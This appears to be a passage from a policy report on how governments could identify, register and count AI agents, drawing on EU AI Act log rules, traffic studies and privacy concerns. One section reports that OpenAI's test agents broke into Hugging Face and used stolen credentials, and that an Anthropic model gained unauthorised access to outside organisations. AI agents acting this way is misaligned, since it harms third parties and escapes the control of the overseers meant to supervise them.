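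### How financial rules treat algorithms and agents

Since 2018, EU law has required investment firms that report a transaction to give one code for the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell, and another for the person or algorithm that chose how to carry out the trade. The firm makes up the codes for algorithms. It must use a different code for each set of software or trading strategy, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm. The report also identifies the client, by a national identification number or similar code for a person and by an international code for a company. Trading venues must require their members to mark orders that come from algorithms, and firms that use algorithms to trade must notify their regulator.

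These rules distinguish the principal from the software, much as the hotel authority would like. An official who finds a strange pattern can pick out every trade made by one algorithm, then ask the firm how that algorithm works. But each firm chooses its own identifying code for an algorithm, so the code has no meaning outside that firm. The code also does not show which running copy of the software placed an order.

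Applying the rules to agents would be harder still. A conventional trading program keeps the same strategy until someone reprograms it, but an agent may choose a new one after reading the news. If the firm had to issue a new identifying code each time, officials could no longer follow the agent, but if the code never changed, it could cover two quite different kinds of behaviour. A regulator could ask for two codes, a permanent one for the agent and another for the version of its model and instructions.

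American guidance on agents is more general. In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that agents may act without a person checking their work, go beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and take so many steps that the outcome becomes hard to trace. It suggested that brokers monitor which systems and data their agents can reach, decide where a person must step in, track the agents' actions and decisions, and restrict what they may do.

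FINRA's guidance creates no new legal requirements, but existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses. The guidance also sets no standard format for an agent's history, so a broker could follow every suggestion and still keep a log that FINRA's staff could not compare with any other broker's.

### Which agents the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

Outside finance, the obvious place to look for a duty to keep agents' records is the EU AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the duties on logs apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, or safety components of them, and systems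 intended for sensitive uses in eight areas listed in Annex III of the act, including recruitment, education, credit and policing.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the act but are not necessarily high-risk. Because the act does not define "agent", *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by the work they do and the people they affect. The last row below applies the same test to the hotel case.

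| What the agent does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screens and ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Processes invoices and payments | Only if it also judges whether people are creditworthy |
| Answers customers and issues refunds | Only if it plays a part in decisions on credit or insurance |
| Writes code, runs marketing or does research | Not for those tasks alone |
| Sets hotel prices and books rooms | No; the only pricing on the list is for life and health insurance |

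The same software can become high-risk when someone puts it to a new use. If the hotel owner started using a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the owner could legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Few small hotel owners would realise this, and an authority could not tell from the assistant's name that its use had changed.

Duties are lighter for agents outside the high-risk group. A provider must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That duty protects natural persons, so it would not require the pricing agent to identify itself to the travel site's server.

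### Logs and access to them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. The act has no such list for a recruitment agent, and Article 12 does not expressly require the agent's log to record who delegated the task or approved a step.

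Standards could fill this gap, but Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the European standard covering logs was still a working draft. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was meant to be checking.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an employer runs a recruitment agent on its own servers, the developer may have no logs to keep. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month period. Financial institutions keep their logs with the other records that financial law requires.

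Article 21 lets a competent authority demand logs from a provider by a "reasoned request". This is fairly close to the second kind of request described above, although the act prescribes no format for the reply and no software interface for sending it. Article 26 has no equivalent for the logs that deployers hold. To get those, an authority would have to use its general powers under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which was written for ordinary products. Article 74 extends those powers to everyone with duties under the AI Act, including deployers.

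The European Commission's *Article 74*, the official online text as amended, gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation of high-risk systems and to the data sets used to train, validate and test them. These authorities, which enforce the act in each country, can get that access through a programming interface where appropriate. The provision does not list operating logs, so it does not let regulators connect directly to a company's logs.

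The act treats logs separately from documentation, though one could argue that a log is a kind of documentation. Article 18 requires providers to keep documentation for ten years, while Article 19 requires them to keep logs for six months. Article 21 likewise covers documents in one paragraph and logs in the next. The technical documentation must include "test logs", but these record how the developer tested the system before selling it. The better reading is that an official can use Article 74's interface to see how a recruitment agent was built, but needs a separate request to find out which applicants it rejected on a given day.

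Even the access that Article 74 gives is uncertain in practice. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) observe in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* that it applies only where "relevant" and "necessary", and the act gives no examples of either. Authorities may also carry out inspections and examine product samples "remotely", which seems to mean from another country, though nothing in the act confirms this. They may see source code only if they need it to assess whether a system complies and have already tried other tests without success.

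The power to examine samples may be more useful for agents than the interface. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that authorities can acquire a product under a cover identity and take it apart to look for evidence. An official could subscribe to a recruitment agent as a fictitious employer, send it matched pairs of applications and see which it rejected. The provider would have no warning and so no chance to tidy its logs, but the test would not reveal what the agent had done for real employers.

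### Registration, and the new dates

Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and its system in an EU database before selling most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, despite falling in a listed area, must also register and give its reasons. This should help officials find providers that have wrongly exempted themselves. Among deployers, only public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems. Article 71 makes most of the database public and machine-readable, but the section for policing, migration and border control is closed.

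An entry in the database contains the provider's name and address, the system's trade name, its purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. It does not list individual agents or the people they act for. If 5,000 employers used the same recruitment agent, the database would show one system. An official could find the provider quickly but would have to ask the provider or the employers which agent had rejected a particular applicant.

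The Digital Omnibus postponed many of these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| The AI Office's new powers over some AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but the database is not ready |
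| Logs, retention and access on request, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment delayed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but not the fifth, which contains the registration duty in Article 49. However, the Commission will not have the database ready until the second half of 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026), and providers cannot register their systems in it before then. They could also argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the EU postponed the article that defines the term. Enforcement of the registration duty before December 2027 therefore seems unlikely.

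Systems put on the market before the start date, such as a recruitment agent, are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Agents change so often that many will probably lose this exemption soon, but companies and officials may well disagree about which changes are significant.

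### What the AI Office and the Commission can demand

The amended act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). The office is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If Meta runs Muse on its own model, the AI Office supervises Muse, while a national authority supervises a pricing firm that rents its model from another company. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act.

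Article 75a comes closest in the act to setting rules for a query interface. The AI Office can make a simple request, which the company may decline, or issue a binding decision. Either way, the office must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. A company that answers a simple request must answer truthfully. A company that defies a decision faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The office can also order a company to explain its AI system and to preserve any data needed to check compliance, which could keep logs from being deleted after six months.

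The office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and Article 75a bars it from using the information for anything else. A consumer authority therefore could not ask it to fetch booking records for a case about hotel prices.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, and test a model through an interface or by examining its source code. It can also tell a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the documents it can demand describe how the provider built and tested the model, not what a customer's agent did with it on a particular day.

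### What the consumer authority could use

The AI Act would help the hotel investigation very little, because the pricing agent is not high-risk and a consumer authority is not one of the act's competent authorities unless its government has designated it as one. Gardhouse and colleagues see a wider problem, since the act gives regulators only intermittent oversight, and agents may need closer and more continuous monitoring.

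The authority would do better to rely on consumer law, which the AI Act leaves untouched. In cross-border cases, EU rules already require each country to give its consumer authority the power to demand relevant data from any person or company, including data that help identify who was involved. The authority could use this power to request the pricing firm's name and the history of the 65 rooms, provided it had reason to suspect a breach of consumer law. However, the firm might not have kept the history or be able to supply it in a readable form.

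Totals, such as the number of agents in use, are the hardest to obtain. The AI Act requires authorities to request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, and to delete the data once the data have served their purpose. It gives them no general power to ask companies how many agents they run. Competition authorities have a better tool, the sector inquiry, which lets them demand information from a whole industry when they suspect that competition is not working properly. An inquiry into hotel bookings could reach the pricing firm, its rivals and every large travel site, but not a reseller unknown to officials.

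## Counting agents, including those that no register lists

A sector inquiry can count only agents from companies that officials already know about. To estimate the rest, the consumer authority has to decide which agents operate in its country, find sources that do not depend on registration, and judge how many agents those sources miss.

### When an agent operates "in" a country

Suppose the seaside town is in Portugal. The owner of hotel 17 lives in Brazil, the pricing firm is in Singapore and runs its agent on servers in Virginia, and the travel site is Dutch. Many of the guests who pay the higher prices come from Britain. Depending on the test, any of these six countries could include the agent in its total.

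| An agent operates where | In this case | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Its principal lives or does business | Brazil | Portugal would count a Portuguese owner's agent that books rooms only in Mexico, but not this one |
| The company that runs it has its office | Singapore | If a large firm moved abroad, thousands of agents would leave the count and go on working as before |
| Its server stands | United States | The operator can move the agent in minutes |
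| The other party to its dealings has its office | The Netherlands, or Portugal if the hotels are the other party | Countries that are home to large platforms would seem to have most of the agents |
| Its effects fall | Portugal and Britain | One agent can affect dozens of countries, and officials may not notice |

The server test is the easiest to apply, because an internet address usually gives a rough location, but it mostly measures where the data centres are. PPC Land reports that Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data, traced 46.1 per cent of Germany's bot traffic to the state of Hesse. Hesse includes Frankfurt and its data centres, but has less than a tenth of Germany's people. Personal agents follow the same pattern. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, which protects websites from bots, sampled requests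 from Muse and found that 99.3 per cent came from cloud and similar infrastructure. The server's address would not show whether a Muse agent worked for someone in Toronto or in Texas.

The EU AI Act combines several tests. Article 2 covers deployers in the EU and providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. The pricing agent's output includes its reservations, which a Dutch site and Portuguese hotels act on, so the act applies to the agent even though the owner, the firm and the server are all outside the EU. It imposes few duties because the agent is not high-risk.

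This rule is a reasonable test of whether EU law applies, but it would be a poor way to count agents. It places the agent in the Union as a whole, so Portugal and the Netherlands could both claim it. An agent that buys one train ticket in Spain would count as much as one that works for a Spanish company all day. The act's preamble also refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, so the firm in Singapore could argue that it never meant its agent to book rooms there.

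Census offices face a similar problem with visitors, and some publish one total for residents and another for everyone present on census night. A government could publish one count of agents whose principals live in the country and another of agents that deal with people or businesses there. Countries could add their first counts together and count few agents twice. The consumer authority needs the second count, because a foreign owner's agent can raise hotel prices as easily as a local owner's.

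### Sources for a map

A government can draw on registers, company reports, surveys, traffic data and research indexes, but they use different units. The register in the AI AGENT Act would list providers, Meta's figures cover people, and McKinsey's cover organisations. Download and traffic figures don't give the number of agents either. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that Americans downloaded Muse 10 million times within 40 days of its launch. DataDome recorded 29.1 million requests from Muse in 12 days, or 2.4 million a day. A day's requests could have come from 2.4 million agents that each loaded one page, or from 24,000 that each loaded a hundred.

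Research indexes count products. The most detailed is the one that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled from information available up to 31 December 2025. They used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and checked their list against other directories. To qualify, a product had to meet all of the following conditions:

- It could work with little supervision, pursue a complex goal, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded tasks.
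- It attracted substantial public interest, or its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies.
- It was on public release, needed no programming to set up and could do general-purpose work.

Thirty products qualified: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms that businesses use to build agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public sources, and they gave the developers four weeks to correct the results. Only four developers sent substantive comments. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, mostly on safety and on how agents behave towards other people's websites.

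The index's most useful findings for officials are about recognising agents. Seven of the 30 products publish a stable name and a list of internet addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21, Staufer and colleagues found no sign that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, so a site can verify where it came from.

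These figures describe products, so a tiny product counts as much as one with millions of users. The index also goes out of date quickly. Muse appeared eight months after its cut-off, and by October it made most of the agent requests in one large set of traffic data.

### What the traffic measurements found

The best published estimate is that AI agents make up about 0.2 per cent of web visitors. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) examined 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November, using Telltale Bot, a detection service that Packer's company sells. Roughly 20,000 visitors were AI agents, and 44 per cent of all visitors were bots of other kinds. Packer counted an agent only if it was an assistant that operated a real browser and could act on the site for a person.

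The sample covers a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. Packer therefore compared the result with a study by Microsoft Clarity, a website analytics service, which found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects, or about 23 per project. If the average project had between 10,000 and 50,000 sessions a month, agents made up roughly 0.05 to 0.25 per cent of them. The monthly session range is a guess, and Clarity's data ended in early September and included only three companies' agents. Still, both sources suggest a share well below 1 per cent.

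The number of agent requests is growing very fast. HUMAN Security, another company that protects websites, recorded 2.6 times as many in October as in September, and about eight times as many as in August. Rijo reports that Muse sent 59 per cent of October's requests, and that Meta and OpenAI together sent 89 per cent. Perplexity's Comet browser led in April with 48 per cent, according to HUMAN Security, but its share had fallen to 3.6 per cent by October. A government that mapped agents in April would therefore have had an outdated list of companies to contact by October.

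Other companies measured the same surge differently. DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from agentic browsers in August and 58.2 million in September. It put Muse's share in September at 33 per cent, but it had detected Muse for only the last nine days of the month. Measures of purchasing also depend on the unit counted. HUMAN found that 1.9 per cent of agents' requests reached a checkout page, while Clarity found that 25 per cent of sessions did. Both figures could be right, because an agent may load dozens of pages before it pays once.

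The largest differences between counts come from the definition of an agent. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, attributes 35 per cent of visits to bots and classes 28 per cent of bot traffic as AI-related. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) reports figures from the data company 51Degrees. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* uses data from Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, and calls all non-human traffic "agent traffic".

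| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Packer | Assistants that operate a browser for a person | 0.2% of visitors |
| Known Agents | All AI-related bots | About 10% of visits |
| Benjamin | AI bots, including those that collect website content | 13% of web traffic |
| Weiss and colleagues | All automated traffic | More than 50% of traffic |

A minister who asked what share of web traffic comes from AI agents could get any of these answers. Most of the difference comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages to train AI models or build search indexes. Crawlers matter to publishers, but they don't carry out tasks such as booking hotel rooms. Two Meta crawlers made half of the nearly 25 billion requests that DataDome calls "AI agent traffic" for July to September. Requests from agentic browsers in September amounted to less than 1 per cent of an average month's total.

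### Asking companies for the figures

A government could avoid some of this guesswork by asking companies how people use their systems. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect such data once AI systems are in use and link it to reports of harm. Companies that host models would report how many people use them and how heavily, by sector and region. Companies that build applications would report what people use them for and how much the AI uses tools such as a browser. Tool use comes closest to a measure of agents, and the paper suggests using it to assess how far AI systems could operate on their own.

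The paper describes a voluntary and a compulsory way to get the data, and both have British precedents. Payment companies already send totals to the Office for National Statistics, which can also require businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Voluntary reporting is quicker to set up, but the companies that take part may not be typical. Figures by sector or region can reveal commercial opportunities to competitors, so companies will want the government to keep those figures confidential.

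The requests would need some changes to produce a count of agents. A model's total workload is a poor measure of how many agents it runs, since one agent that works all night may use more computing power than a thousand short conversations. Officials should ask how many agents were active in a given month, for how many principals and in which countries, and should give every company the same definition of an agent. They also have to remove duplicates, because the agent at hotel 17 will be counted twice if both the pricing firm and the AI company that rents out the model report it.

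### Estimating how many agents a register misses

Officials can estimate a register's coverage by comparing it with a second, independent list. Suppose a register lists 2,000 booking agents. A travel site separately takes a sample of the agents that use it and finds 500, of which 200 are in the register. If registered and unregistered agents have the same chance of turning up in the sample, the register should include the same share of all booking agents as it does of the sample, which is 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent. The total is therefore

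2,000 × 500 / 200 = 5,000

On this estimate, the register is missing 3,000 booking agents. Biologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake, and census offices use it to estimate how many people they missed. With a random sample of this size, chance alone could put the estimate between about 4,500 and 5,500.

The error is much larger if the same agents tend to appear in both lists. This is likely, because an operator who obeys the law will probably register an agent and also let it identify itself to the travel site, while an operator with something to hide will do neither. Suppose there are really 10,000 booking agents, of which 2,000 are registered and 8,000 are not. The site recognises 10 per cent of the registered agents (200) but only 3.75 per cent of the others (300). The sample again contains 500 agents, 200 of them registered, so the authority again estimates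 a total of 5,000. The true total is twice that, and the register covers only 20 per cent of it.

More generally, let R be the number of registered agents and U the number of unregistered ones. Let p be the chance that the site recognises a registered agent and q the chance that it recognises an unregistered one. On average, the method gives

estimate = R + U × q / p

The estimate is correct if p and q are equal, and too low if q is smaller than p. Agents that the site can never recognise have a q of zero and add nothing to the estimate. A larger sample would not correct this, because it reduces only random error.

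Missed matches between the lists make the estimate too high. If 50 of the 200 registered agents used a different identifier on the travel site, officials would find only 150 matches and calculate a total of 6,667 instead of 5,000. Register entries for agents that no longer run also raise the estimate, which is a serious problem when many agents last only minutes. If the register is up to date and the matching is good, officials can treat 5,000 as a minimum.

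A third list can show how large the bias is, particularly if it does not depend on operators' cooperation. Suppose officials trace the agents behind a random selection of suspicious bookings and find only 10 per cent of them in the register, compared with 40 per cent of those in the site's sample. Agents behind suspicious bookings may be unusually likely to avoid registration, so 10 per cent is probably too low for booking agents as a whole. The register's true coverage would then lie between the two figures.

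### Agents that stay outside the lists

Four groups of agents are especially hard to count. The first acts through its user's ordinary browser. *FP-Agent*, a study of browsing agents, separates agents that run in the cloud from those that run on the user's computer, either as a browser extension or inside an agentic browser. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026) explains that a local agent may send a website the same cookies, account details and device signals as its user would, so that it looks like a logged-in customer. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is clicking.

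HUMAN can detect at least some such agents, since it attributes 5.2 per cent of October's agent requests to OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tests ways to identify agents from the timing of their requests, the technical details of their connections and their interactions with a page. Nobody knows how many agents such methods miss, because finding out would require a separate list of the agents that were present.

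Setting up servers and waiting for agents to visit does not work well either. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers left web servers open to the public from January to May 2026 and recorded the unsolicited visits. They saw many crawlers and security scanners, but no clear match with the agents under study. Agents visit sites to complete tasks, and few people would have had a reason to send one to a research server. Officials would do better to sample visitors to busy travel and shopping sites.

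Agents on privately run open-weight models form another group. Developers of these models publish the numbers that make them up, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run them. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company still hosts the model if the operator rents a server, but operators who own their hardware are small and scattered, and collecting data from them on a large scale would be difficult. Many have good reasons to keep their work private, such as protecting customers' data.

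A national register will miss foreign agents unless the law requires them to register and businesses check that they have. Internal agents, which companies run for their own work, may never deal with an outsider. The AI Agent Index excludes internal products, and web traffic data include internal agents only when they visit someone else's site. Suppliers of business software know more. Salesforce reports that its retail and travel customers averaged more than 100,000 agent actions per account, but this figure would help with a count only if Salesforce also published the number of agents.

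Cloud providers, payment firms and the platforms that agents use can each see part of what these agents do.

| | Cloud provider | Payment firm | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in its user's browser | Little, unless it also hosts the model | An ordinary payment by the cardholder | A logged-in customer, perhaps with machine-like timing |
| Agent on a privately run open-weight model | Who rents the server and how much computing power they use; nothing if the operator owns the computer | The operator's payment, if the agent buys something by card | Requests from a rented server or a home connection |
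| Foreign agent | Its server and customer account, if it uses that provider | The card's country and the seller | The transaction, and an address that may locate only the server |
| Internal agent | A company's general use of rented computers | Usually nothing | Nothing until the agent acts outside the company |

No single company could give the authority a complete list, and combining their records would expose a great deal about people who have no agents. The payment firm, for instance, would have to hand over every hotel payment so officials could look for the few that software made. A better approach is for each company to estimate its own total and for officials to check a small sample. Even then, outsiders may not learn of an internal agent until it causes them trouble.

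### How Hugging Face's attacker was traced to OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal agents that OpenAI was testing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, says the intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

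Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial AI models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers. It reconstructed the order of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days.

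On 16 July Hugging Face published its findings and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was or which model it used. It could count the attacker's actions but not the agents, which worked from many short-lived environments. The first figure for the number of agents came from METR's later investigation.

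The two companies discovered the source almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI read the disclosure on 16 July and contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI might be a victim too. By 19 July it was investigating a break-in on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

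The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after the disclosure. OpenAI said in the announcement that its security team had spotted the unusual traffic internally, according to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. That is compatible with Willison's timeline, in which OpenAI saw signs of trouble on its own systems before connecting them with Hugging Face.

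Hugging Face needed hours to reconstruct what the agents had done, but 11 days passed between the start of the intrusion and the discovery of who was behind it. The discovery also depended on the operator being willing to ask Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, which a criminal would not have done. An authority might have found the source sooner if, on 16 July, it could have asked every large AI developer to search its logs for a few of those credentials. That search would not have found an attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer, because no developer would have had logs of the activity.

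### The European Commission's inquiries

Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had followed up with requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The request to Anthropic concerned a recent model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews's account that the office wrote to both companies because it was not satisfied with the documents they had volunteered. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

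*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Some argue that the tests fall under an exemption for research. Article 2 exempts research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to test anything on outsiders' servers. The Commission could answer that an exemption for laboratory work should not cover an agent that has left the laboratory. The Commission's reading seems more sensible, but no court has ruled on it.

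By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

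## How much the state should be able to see

The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern tests that the two companies ran. If officials had similar access to the histories of personal agents, they could see what millions of people buy, whom they write to and which clinics they visit. A consumer authority investigating 300 complaints about hotels needs only a tiny part of that. A government must therefore decide what officials may see, on what grounds, and how much companies should record.

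### The argument against broad legibility

The argument has four premises.

1. An agent's history is also a record of its user's life.
2. People find new uses for records that somebody collected for another purpose.
3. A central store of histories attracts thieves.
4. Officials govern by the categories in their records, and overlook or damage whatever does not fit.

If all four are true, broad legibility can do harm even when the officials who set it up mean well.

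For the first premise, Flanagan compares an outsider learning that a traveller visited several airline websites with one learning that the traveller told an agent to find a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and allowed for a job interview without the employer finding out. The instruction reveals what the traveller wanted and which decisions they were willing to hand over. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because most of an agent's activity passes through one company, its deployer.

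This premise is much weaker for agents that work for firms. The pricing agent's history consists mostly of room rates and reservations. Even with a personal agent, an official who wants to know who made one booking needs only a name from its history. The premise therefore supports keeping requests narrow, but it is a poor reason to refuse them all. Replying that companies already hold these histories doesn't answer the premise either, because a company, unlike the state, cannot arrest anyone.

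Google's Location History is a precedent for the second premise. Google recorded phones' locations to improve its apps and show users their own movements. Police then began to use "geofence" warrants, which require a company to reveal whose phones were near a crime. Google received 982 of these in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A law can restrict records to one purpose, as the EU AI Act does for information that the AI Office demands. But a later parliament can repeal that restriction while the records still exist, so the restriction protects people best when there are few old records to reuse.

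Thefts from government databases support the third premise. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2021 a hacker exploited a flaw in an Estonian government service to download nearly 290,000 identity photos, which makes Cybernetica's warnings about weakly protected agent codes more credible. These thefts are a reason to prefer the mixed system, which leaves full histories with the companies, though its small central register of names would still need strong protection.

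### What a register would flatten

The fourth premise comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony tried to forecast their income from timber. They measured forests using tables of standard trees and ignored the fodder, berries, medicinal plants and game on which villagers relied. Foresters then planted new forests to match the tables, with a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew very well, but production fell by 20 to 30 per cent in many places over the next two or three generations, because the trees had depended on undergrowth, insects and fungi that the foresters had cleared away.

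Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that people gain from long experience of one place. He argues that officials destroy this knowledge when they remake the world to match their simplified records. People also adapt to what officials count. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, so peasants built houses with fewer of them, and Scott reports that their health suffered for more than a century. If a government charged a fee for each registered agent, operators would probably run many agents under one entry, making them harder for officials to tell apart than before.

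Some facts about agents would be lost even from an honest and complete register.

| What officials would see | What the entry leaves out | The likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: "travel booking" | The agent also reads its user's email and orders medicine | Officials apply only the travel rules |
| One responsible entity | Two business partners share the agent and give it conflicting instructions | The wrong partner gets the fine |
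| The model on the day of registration | New memories and instructions have changed how the agent behaves | Officials rely on an old test |
| An unusually high number of requests | The user has a disability and needs the agent to use any website | A site blocks the user as a nuisance |
| 65 rooms reserved and cancelled | The town's hotels have always let sailing clubs hold rooms before the regatta | An ordinary custom looks like manipulation |

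The authority could avoid the last mistake by asking a few hotel owners in the town before writing a rule or accusing anyone. It would not learn from any field in a register that it should ask them.

But local knowledge does not always serve the public. The nobles and clergy who interpreted local conditions for French ministers took advantage of their position, and the pricing firm is in a similar position if nobody else can explain what its agent did. Scott also thought the worst disasters required more than simplification. They required officials with great confidence in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. A register under a democratic government, with courts that hear appeals, is unlikely to end as badly as the forests did, but it could still put an honest tour operator through a year of legal trouble.

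### Privacy, and power over the people who use agents

Chan and colleagues compare three ways to make agents visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier reveals little by itself, but the information attached to it may include the user's name and the goals the user has set. With real-time monitoring, software checks each action as it happens and doesn't have to keep a copy. This works for clear rules, such as a spending limit, but not for harm that appears months later. Logs are the most useful to investigators, but they also reveal the most about users. Some business customers buy AI services on condition that the provider keeps no logs.

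Visibility can also increase the power of a few companies. To monitor agents that people run for themselves, a government would have to go through cloud providers or the websites that agents use. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of cloud providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful websites admitted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers, even ones that kept excessive logs or served speakers of smaller languages badly. Hadfield's plan to make businesses refuse unregistered agents carries the same risk if registration is expensive or only large companies can arrange it.

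The paper proposes several remedies. One is open-source software that people could use to give their own agents identifiers, supported by free certificates. This would follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for secure websites. Another is to require identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens, or for businesses above a certain size. A third is to reduce liability for users who adopt the measures, while still allowing agents without them to trade.

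Free certificates are the best answer to the worry about power, because people could identify their agents without becoming customers of a large company. Starting with businesses would do more for privacy, because it would cover the pricing firm but leave out the thousands of travellers whose agents hold a spare room or two.

Flanagan finds that the need to identify an agent depends on the purpose. A website that wants to give agents a better service needs to know only that the visitor is software. It can also check that an agent has permission to spend €100 without learning whose money it is. Working out who should pay for a mistake is most likely to require a name, usually after the mistake has happened.

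### European law and data minimisation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. Nannini and colleagues find that the GDPR applies to nearly every agent, and that separate rules on confidential communications apply when an agent reads emails or messages.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The company's agent could download the list, which would expose every guest. It could instead ask the organiser about that one employee, or use a zero-knowledge method to confirm the fact without exposing anyone. The hotel authority has much the same choice between copying a travel site's entire booking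 records, asking about hotel 17, and asking for proof that nobody exceeded a limit.

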